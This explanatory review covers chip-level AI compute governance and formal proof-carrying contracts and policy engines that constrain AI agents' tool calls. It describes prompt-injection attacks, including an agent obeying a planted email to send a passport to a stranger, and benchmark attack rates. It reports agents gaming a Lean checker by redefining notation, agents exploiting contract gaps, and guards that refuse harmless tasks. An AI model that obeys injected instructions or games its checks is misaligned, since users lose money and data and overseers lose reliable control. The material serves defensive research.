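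AI chips are hard to seal because they get so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Sealing a whole rack would be quicker to design, but if each of 72 chips has a 2% chance of failing within a year, the chance that at least one will fail is 77%. Ideally nobody would ever open the rack to replace a failed chip, so the designers could include spares.

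| Part of FlexHEG | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Small processors inside GPUs, programmable network cards | A published design that outsiders can audit, with access to the chip's data |
| Measurements | A prototype that tracks a chip's power use | Data that an owner can't fake |
| Enclosure | Tamper-responsive boxes for small cryptographic processors | A version for a chip that gives off 1,200 watts |
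| Rule updates | Digital signatures, signed firmware | Agreement on who approves a change |

Petrie and Aarne found four cryptographic devices on sale with the highest US government rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne still think governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. This is a serious weakness because FlexHEG is meant partly for treaties between governments. It matters less if the cost per device is high, since a government would have to open thousands of enclosures without anyone noticing.

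The original aim was to have FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Petrie and Aarne's own figures made this unlikely for a version built into the chips. They estimated that, from the day a chipmaker started developing it, this version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware from the most advanced AI work. Replacing each server's network card with a FlexHEG version would be faster. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described full governance by the chip itself as unavailable for most hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences and fixed sets in parallel.

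### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a rule forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a US export rule of January 2025 that used the same figure.) A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,170 years.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take ten thousand chips 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, at full use, and each chip would perform 10²² operations. A chip answering customers' questions at full use for the same period would also perform 10²² operations, and both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying matrices. A chip's own operation count is therefore not enough to determine whether the rule has been broken.

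A limit of 10²² operations per chip wouldn't work either. It would shut down the customer-service chips after 116 days, while a company with 100,000 chips could still reach 10²⁷ operations.

The chips therefore have to share their counts. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and keep a signed record of which chips it exchanged data with. The system could then add up the counts of all the chips that worked on the same job.

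If each file of weights carries only a running total of the operations behind it, adding the totals when weights are combined can count the same work twice. Suppose two chips start with copies of a model that took 10 units of work. Each does one more unit, and they combine their results. The true total is 12, but the sum is 11 + 11 = 22, because it counts the original 10 units twice. If they copy the combined model and repeat the process, after ten rounds the true total is 30 and the running total is 12,286. The record must therefore list each piece of work separately, with the chip and the time, so that the system can count it once.

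A developer could also split the run by saving the weights after 9 × 10²⁵ operations and loading them on other chips as if they were new. To prevent this, the record has to stay attached to the saved file, and chips have to reject weights that have no record. But then they would also reject every model trained on ordinary hardware, unless the rule made an exception, which a developer could use to cheat.

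The rule must also define what counts as an operation. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. If 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the limit in about half the time.

### Training or inference?

Even an exact count of operations doesn't show what they were for. Traffic between chips gives some indication, because chips that train a model together have to keep combining their changes to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. Copies of a finished model can answer different customers without exchanging anything. A limit on traffic between groups of chips would therefore slow a conventional training run much more than a chatbot service.

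The contents of memory provide better evidence, because the weights change during training and stay the same during inference. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the hardware stores hashes of memory snapshots taken at random times. The developer later gives an auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that produced the changes between them. Such an audit would reveal trade secrets, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer the guarantee processor to do the checking. The developer would declare what the chips are computing, and the guarantee processor could recompute a sample. Rechecking the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, for instance, would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's power.

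Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. A model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Most of the operations may go into writing the answers, which is inference. The answers take up only a few bytes per word, so the traffic looks like a chatbot's apart from an occasional new copy of the weights. A company might also generate answers for paying customers and decide months later to train another model on them. Nothing in the chips could show, when the answers were generated, that they would later be used for training. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether generating them counts as training.

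### Where proof comes in

These designs make little use of formal proof. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on some of the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified. A guarantee processor could be simple enough to verify formally too. It would be useful to prove that the processor never sends a session key to a chip without a valid approval, and that the recorded total never exceeds 10²⁶ unless the system has received a licence. The verification of the seL4 kernel suggests that proofs about a program of this size are feasible.

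Such theorems would assume, not prove, that the counts are accurate and that nobody has opened the enclosure. Makers of secure enclosures publish little about how the enclosures work, partly because they rely on that secrecy. The "guarantee" in FlexHEG is a signed certificate, and anyone who stole the signing key could forge it, as they could an attestation report. Petrie and Aarne compare automated checking to a "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof". The comparison is fair for privacy, but a real zero-knowledge proof would remain convincing even if the company had taken its own chips apart.

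### The Chip Security Act

The location check is the only one of these mechanisms close to becoming US law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would give the Commerce Department a year to require location verification on such chips before export. According to PolicyRisk, another clause would have the department study additional mechanisms, including how well they resist tampering and what it would cost to defeat them at scale.

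A later substitute text, also from the House Rules Committee, is looser. It accepts regular on-site audits, or certificates from US companies that keep control of the chips, as alternatives to measuring delays. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. It puts the cost of the mandate on industry at less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only supplying information to the government. For legal reasons, it excludes the cost of anything a company must do to get an export licence, including adding security mechanisms to its chips.

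The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. A week earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In May the Senate passed a separate bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports.

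By December, the Chip Security Act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would also require the Commerce Department to introduce licensing for remote access to AI chips, which location checks can't detect. As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill.

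### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required features could make American chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. New firmware code can contain bugs, so the concern is reasonable, especially if every advanced chip runs the same code.

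In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one. Still, a location check is far from a kill switch, because the server estimates roughly where the chip is without needing access to the customer's data or the power to turn the chip off. The objection is much stronger against offline licensing, which gives the issuer the same power to shut down chips as the expiring tokens in the 2023 proposal.

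Supporters also expect location checks to allow more exports, since the government could approve a sale and then confirm that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. The Action Fund argues that without these checks, officials must choose between broad restrictions that send buyers to Chinese suppliers and sales that make smuggling easier.

China also objects to the bills. In July 2026, when senators planned to add all three to their own defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Foreign buyers also have reason to worry about a chip that another government can locate. FlexHEG's designers try to address this by publishing the guarantee processor's design and letting outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

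In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software for data centres, which can show where its GPUs are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes the software as opt-in. Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

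Nvidia then decided to require smaller AI cloud companies outside the US to use its tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

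This kind of software won't find a smuggled chip if the new owner never installs it. Inspectors can still use it to learn, for example, that a customer who bought 10,000 chips can account for only 6,000, and start their search there. Chips that smugglers have already delivered are harder to reach because their owners have a strong incentive to refuse a firmware update. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Owners of existing chips could avoid the check by keeping them off any network that enforces it.

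## Contracts that make an AI agent prove each action

Chip controls limit how much an AI system can compute, but they can't distinguish a payment to a hotel from a payment to a thief. A rule about payments has to apply to the agent's tool calls, its requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or book a room. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that the agent supply a proof, before each call runs, that the call complies with an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the call only if the proof is correct.

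The proposal, PC2 for short, applies Necula's idea to single actions instead of whole programs. The agent can change its plans as it goes because each proof covers only its next action. A person could use PC2 to restrict their own assistant, which might make mistakes or obey instructions a stranger hid in an email (prompt injection). A client could also use it when hiring another company's agent, which may have different interests.

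### The travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has four main terms:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR to travel, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The Airlock holds a separate 300 EUR in escrow. The agency gets this money once it has confirmed rooms for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets it back.

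The first three terms are clauses, which must hold at every moment. Together they form an invariant:

spent ≤ 2000 ∧ discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(h, n, m) ∈ booked: rating(h) ≥ 7.

Here ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every". The set discl contains everyone who has received the passport, and each booking (h, n, m) consists of a hotel, a night and an amount. An "expert", in this case an AI model and a prompt that both parties chose when they signed, rates hotels from photos and reviews.

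The agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. These let it rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. The Airlock holds the passport, and the agent never sees the passport's contents.

### Proving a 900 EUR booking

Each tool comes with a description of what it might do. Write D(s, s′) if, according to this description, a call that starts in state s may pass through state s′. The agent has to consider every state s that matches what it can see and satisfies the clauses. For each one, it must prove that:

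1. D(s, s′) holds for at least one s′;
2. every s′ for which D(s, s′) holds satisfies the clauses.

This is the call's obligation. Without the first part, the agent could make a call that the description doesn't cover, and the second part would be vacuously true.

Suppose the agent has booked nothing yet, the expert has given Hotel Aurora an 8, and the agent wants to book it for the first night for up to 900 EUR. Suppose also that, according to the booking tool's description, either the booking fails and the records stay the same, or the tool adds 900 to spent and (Aurora, 1, 900) to booked. If the booking fails, the clauses still hold because they held before. If it succeeds, spent is 900 (below 2,000), nobody new has received the passport, and the only booked hotel has a rating of 8. The obligation is therefore true, and a one-line Lean script proves it by checking both cases.

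This proof relies on the agent knowing how much it has already spent. If the contract hid that number, the agent would have to prove the obligation for every total the clauses allow, including 2,000. Adding 900 to 2,000 would exceed the budget, so no proof would exist even if the agent had spent nothing.

Before trying the Aurora, the agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The room costs only 260 EUR, but the expert hasn't rated the hotel. A successful booking would add a hotel without a qualifying rating to `booked`, so the second part of the obligation is false and has no proof. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same rating because the Airlock has recorded the first answer.

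Later, the agent receives an emailed request, supposedly from the visa office, to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and it tries to comply. One possible outcome is discl = {stranger}, which is not a subset of {consulate}, so this obligation is false too. The Airlock stops the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, from the contract and what the agent can see. An agent that wrote its own obligation could redefine the notation to make the statement trivially true, then send a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where agents exploited a Lean submission system this way.

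The state may also change while the agent searches for a proof. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent's proof must still be valid after a stated number of these steps, and then it expires.

Like the heater's backup controller, the control routine needs some room to act. In a second example, an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Say the budget is 1,000 EUR, the jobs cost 6 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The contract therefore requires

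bill + 6 × 5 ≤ 1000

while the jobs run normally, which limits the bill to 970. If the control routine checks once a minute, it has to stop the jobs as soon as it finds a bill above 964.

### Commitment and completion

According to the first main theorem, the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The theorem makes four assumptions:

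- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- Each tool's description includes every state that can occur during a call.
- The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and never breaks them afterwards.
- The Airlock runs as designed. In particular, it performs exactly the call whose proof it checked.

The proof is by induction. The clauses hold when the contract starts. If they hold before a call, the accepted proof shows that they hold throughout it, and the control routine preserves them until the next call. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so the theorem covers malicious agents as well as careless ones.

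Under the second theorem, a contract has three possible outcomes. It may never start because its starting conditions were not met, it may settle, in which case the goal held when settlement began, or the control routine may terminate it, for example near the deadline. In the travel example, the agent claims its payment before the visa arrives, and the Airlock refuses. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the same claim succeeds. The Airlock then pays the 300 EUR without asking the family, so they can't withhold it.

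Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will do anything useful. If the agent finds no proofs, it makes no calls, and the family eventually gets its 300 EUR back.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, with the assumptions written out, so anyone can check that the guarantees follow from those assumptions.

### From the records to the money

The clauses describe the Airlock's records, just as the heater's contract described a number in memory. Concluding that the family really pays no more than 2,000 EUR requires two further assumptions. The first, fidelity, is that the records remain a valid description of the world. The second, adequacy, is that if the records satisfy the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties specified.

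For payments, part of the argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose the payment provider issues a virtual card for each purchase. For purchase j, let aⱼ be the amount the merchant has charged, uⱼ the card's limit and rⱼ the amount the Airlock has reserved in its ledger. If

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

for every purchase, then total charges can't exceed total reservations, which the clause limits to 2,000 EUR. The Airlock must reserve the money before it asks for the card, because a merchant might charge the card before the Airlock hears back. The provider must also enforce the limits. If it lets merchants exceed them by 5%, reservations of 2,000 EUR could produce charges of 2,100, unless the Airlock reserves the extra 5% too.

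Working this out for every contract would be tedious, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for services such as payments and bookings. Each module would include its tools, with their descriptions and proofs. The parties would also record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. A hotel, for example, would be responsible for holding the rooms it has confirmed.

The guarantee also depends on isolating the agent, because an agent that knew the family's card number could spend money that never appeared in the ledger. The designers would run it in a sandbox with no network access, except perhaps to the company that hosts its language model. That company would see whatever the agent sends to the model, so the contract has to treat the company as a recipient of the data.

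Both parties use remote attestation to check which Airlock software is running. Researchers have forged attestation reports with cheap equipment on machines they controlled, so Ciliberto and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that attestation lets anyone host the Airlock. A travel agency that hosted it would have access to the machine holding the escrow and a motive to cheat. The proposal also mentions an independent host that both sides trust, which would be much safer.

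The expert's verdict counts as the truth, so the theorems hold even if it gives a terrible hotel a 9. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. The Airlock reuses a rating only for the same hotel and the same evidence, so an agent that could choose the evidence might keep submitting new photos until the hotel got a 7. To guard against both, the parties can fix the evidence in advance, limit repeated requests and test the expert on misleading examples before they sign.

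### Policy engines

Most formal checks on agents use a policy engine, which decides by fixed rules whether a call may run. The agent doesn't have to prove anything, but the author of the rules has to make sure every call the rules permit is safe. For the family's trip, a simple rule might allow at most 600 EUR a night. This keeps three nights within the budget, but it rejects a first night at 900 EUR even if the next two cost 500 each, for a total of only 1,900. PC2 would allow all three bookings.

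Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the least restrictive safe test. Any call that a safe rule permits also meets the obligation, given the same tool descriptions and view of the state. For the travel contract this advantage is small, because the obligation only requires adding amounts and looking up a rating. A policy engine with the rule "spent + amount ≤ 2000" would allow the same spending. Proofs from the agent become more useful when no program can reliably decide whether a call is safe, or when nobody has worked out the right rule in advance.

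In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine with rules written in Lean. They proved once that its decisions match a separate formal definition of the rules, so it needs no new proof for each call. The rules can refer to earlier events, for example by letting an agent cancel a flight only after looking up its details. The policies for retail, airline and telecom customer service contain 45 rules in 583 lines.

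They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, on two benchmarks. τ²-bench consists of customer-service tasks, and DTap tests both direct prompt injection and injection through text that a tool returns.

| | No guard | LeanGuard, with feedback on refused calls |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed (τ²-bench) | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Episodes in which an AI judge found a broken rule (τ²-bench) | 9.7% | 6.5% |
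| Direct attacks that succeeded (DTap) | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded (DTap) | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed (DTap) | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. LeanGuard stopped every such call before it ran, and the agents still completed nearly as many tasks. Task completion fell to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without telling the agent which rule it had broken. The judge, which makes mistakes, still found broken rules in 6.5% of episodes, partly because the Lean policy covers only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce.

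The results on attacks are less impressive than they look because agents in the DTap test had permission only to read records. LeanGuard therefore also blocked harmless tasks that required a change. The success rate on harmless tasks stayed the same in telecom, where those tasks needed no changes.

Sankar and colleagues also built a search for permitted alternatives to a refused call. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks to spend 70 more, the search might return 40, with a proof that the policy allows it. It found a permitted alternative, typically in about two milliseconds, for 88 of 252 calls that the engine had refused because of a wrong value. The running system doesn't use this search yet.

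Several other systems were tested on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn written policies into checks on tool calls. Without these checks, attacks on an agent running the Gemma model succeeded in 46.5% of banking cases and 70.5% of Slack cases. With them, the benchmark counted no successful attacks in either group, but it missed some payments that attackers had diverted. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's call directly. Formal rules reduced the attack success rate from 75% to zero for money transfers and from 87.5% to zero for password changes.

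Strict rules can interfere with legitimate work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a single rule flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs in a test on recorded AgentDojo runs. Formal guarantees may also not cover the version that researchers tested. *PACE* (2026) defines a certified design, but all its experiments use a variant that can send a repaired call without certifying it again.

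FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), applies rules written in the logic language Datalog to the history of an agent's actions. Like PC2, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) requires Lean certificates for each action, but its runtime checks the postcondition after performing the action, which is too late if the agent has emailed a passport to the wrong person. PC2 requires a proof about every possible outcome before the action is performed.

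Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements, such as attack rates, task completion rates or times for finding proofs. Their session with the two hotels is an illustration with only schematic proof scripts. The researchers leave evaluation to future work. They say it should count rejected calls as well as violations, so that a system that refuses everything doesn't look successful, and the DTap results show why counting both matters.

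### What an agent can do within the clauses

Some attacks in these tests succeeded without breaking a rule. In one *NOMOS* test, an agent running the model Llama emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The written policy didn't forbid it. In the banking tests, attackers diverted payments to recipients the user already knew. In *Bounded Agents*, four of the missed attacks used a combination of tools that the policy didn't cover.

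The travel contract also has gaps. Its formulas don't specify a destination, so the agent could book the first night in Lisbon, the second in Oslo and the third in Athens, and still collect its 300 EUR once the visa arrives. Among hotels rated 7 or more, it could choose the one that pays the highest commission. It could also spend 2,000 EUR on non-refundable rooms before it knows whether the consulate will grant the visa, and if the consulate refuses, the contract returns only the escrow.

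Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that gaps like these are normal. They compare the reward function that defines an AI system's goal to a contract with a human worker. Economists have long held that complete contracts are impossible in practice, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting terms for each one costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

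Human contracts work anyway, largely because laws and customs fill the gaps. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and pays for each box. The worker will walk around a vase that is in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that engineers could fix this by programming a community's norms into the robot, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, people might not care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would rather build AI that can consult the community's norms, as a person does.

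PC2 enforces only the terms the parties wrote down. Automatic payment makes a gap in the goal more costly, because the family can't stop the agency from collecting its fee for the trip to three cities. The family could still go to court afterwards, since the company behind an agent may be liable for what the agent does.

Ciliberto and colleagues cite and accept this argument, writing that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". They mainly propose better drafting. AI "formalizers" would translate the parties' wishes into clauses, then look for outcomes that meet every clause but that nobody wants, such as a flight and a hotel on different dates. The parties could also start from templates that others have already reviewed. An expert can fill some gaps, much as a judge interprets a contract, but only on questions that the parties thought to assign to it. The parties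 would record any remaining gaps they know about as accepted risks. Nobody has yet tested how well this works.

Even a contract with gaps can limit the damage. If the assumptions hold, the worst possible agent can cost the family at most 2,300 EUR, including the fee, and can't send the passport to a stranger. Many people would accept that risk to avoid approving every booking themselves. The approach suits purchases like this one, where most of the possible harm can be measured in money, better than open-ended work, where the things an agent could damage are harder to list.

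A contract can also suit both parties but harm someone else. Two hotels could have their pricing agents sign contracts never to charge less than 200 EUR a night. Price-fixing agreements often collapse because one side secretly undercuts the other, and the Airlock would prevent that. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts, but leave open who would decide which ones.
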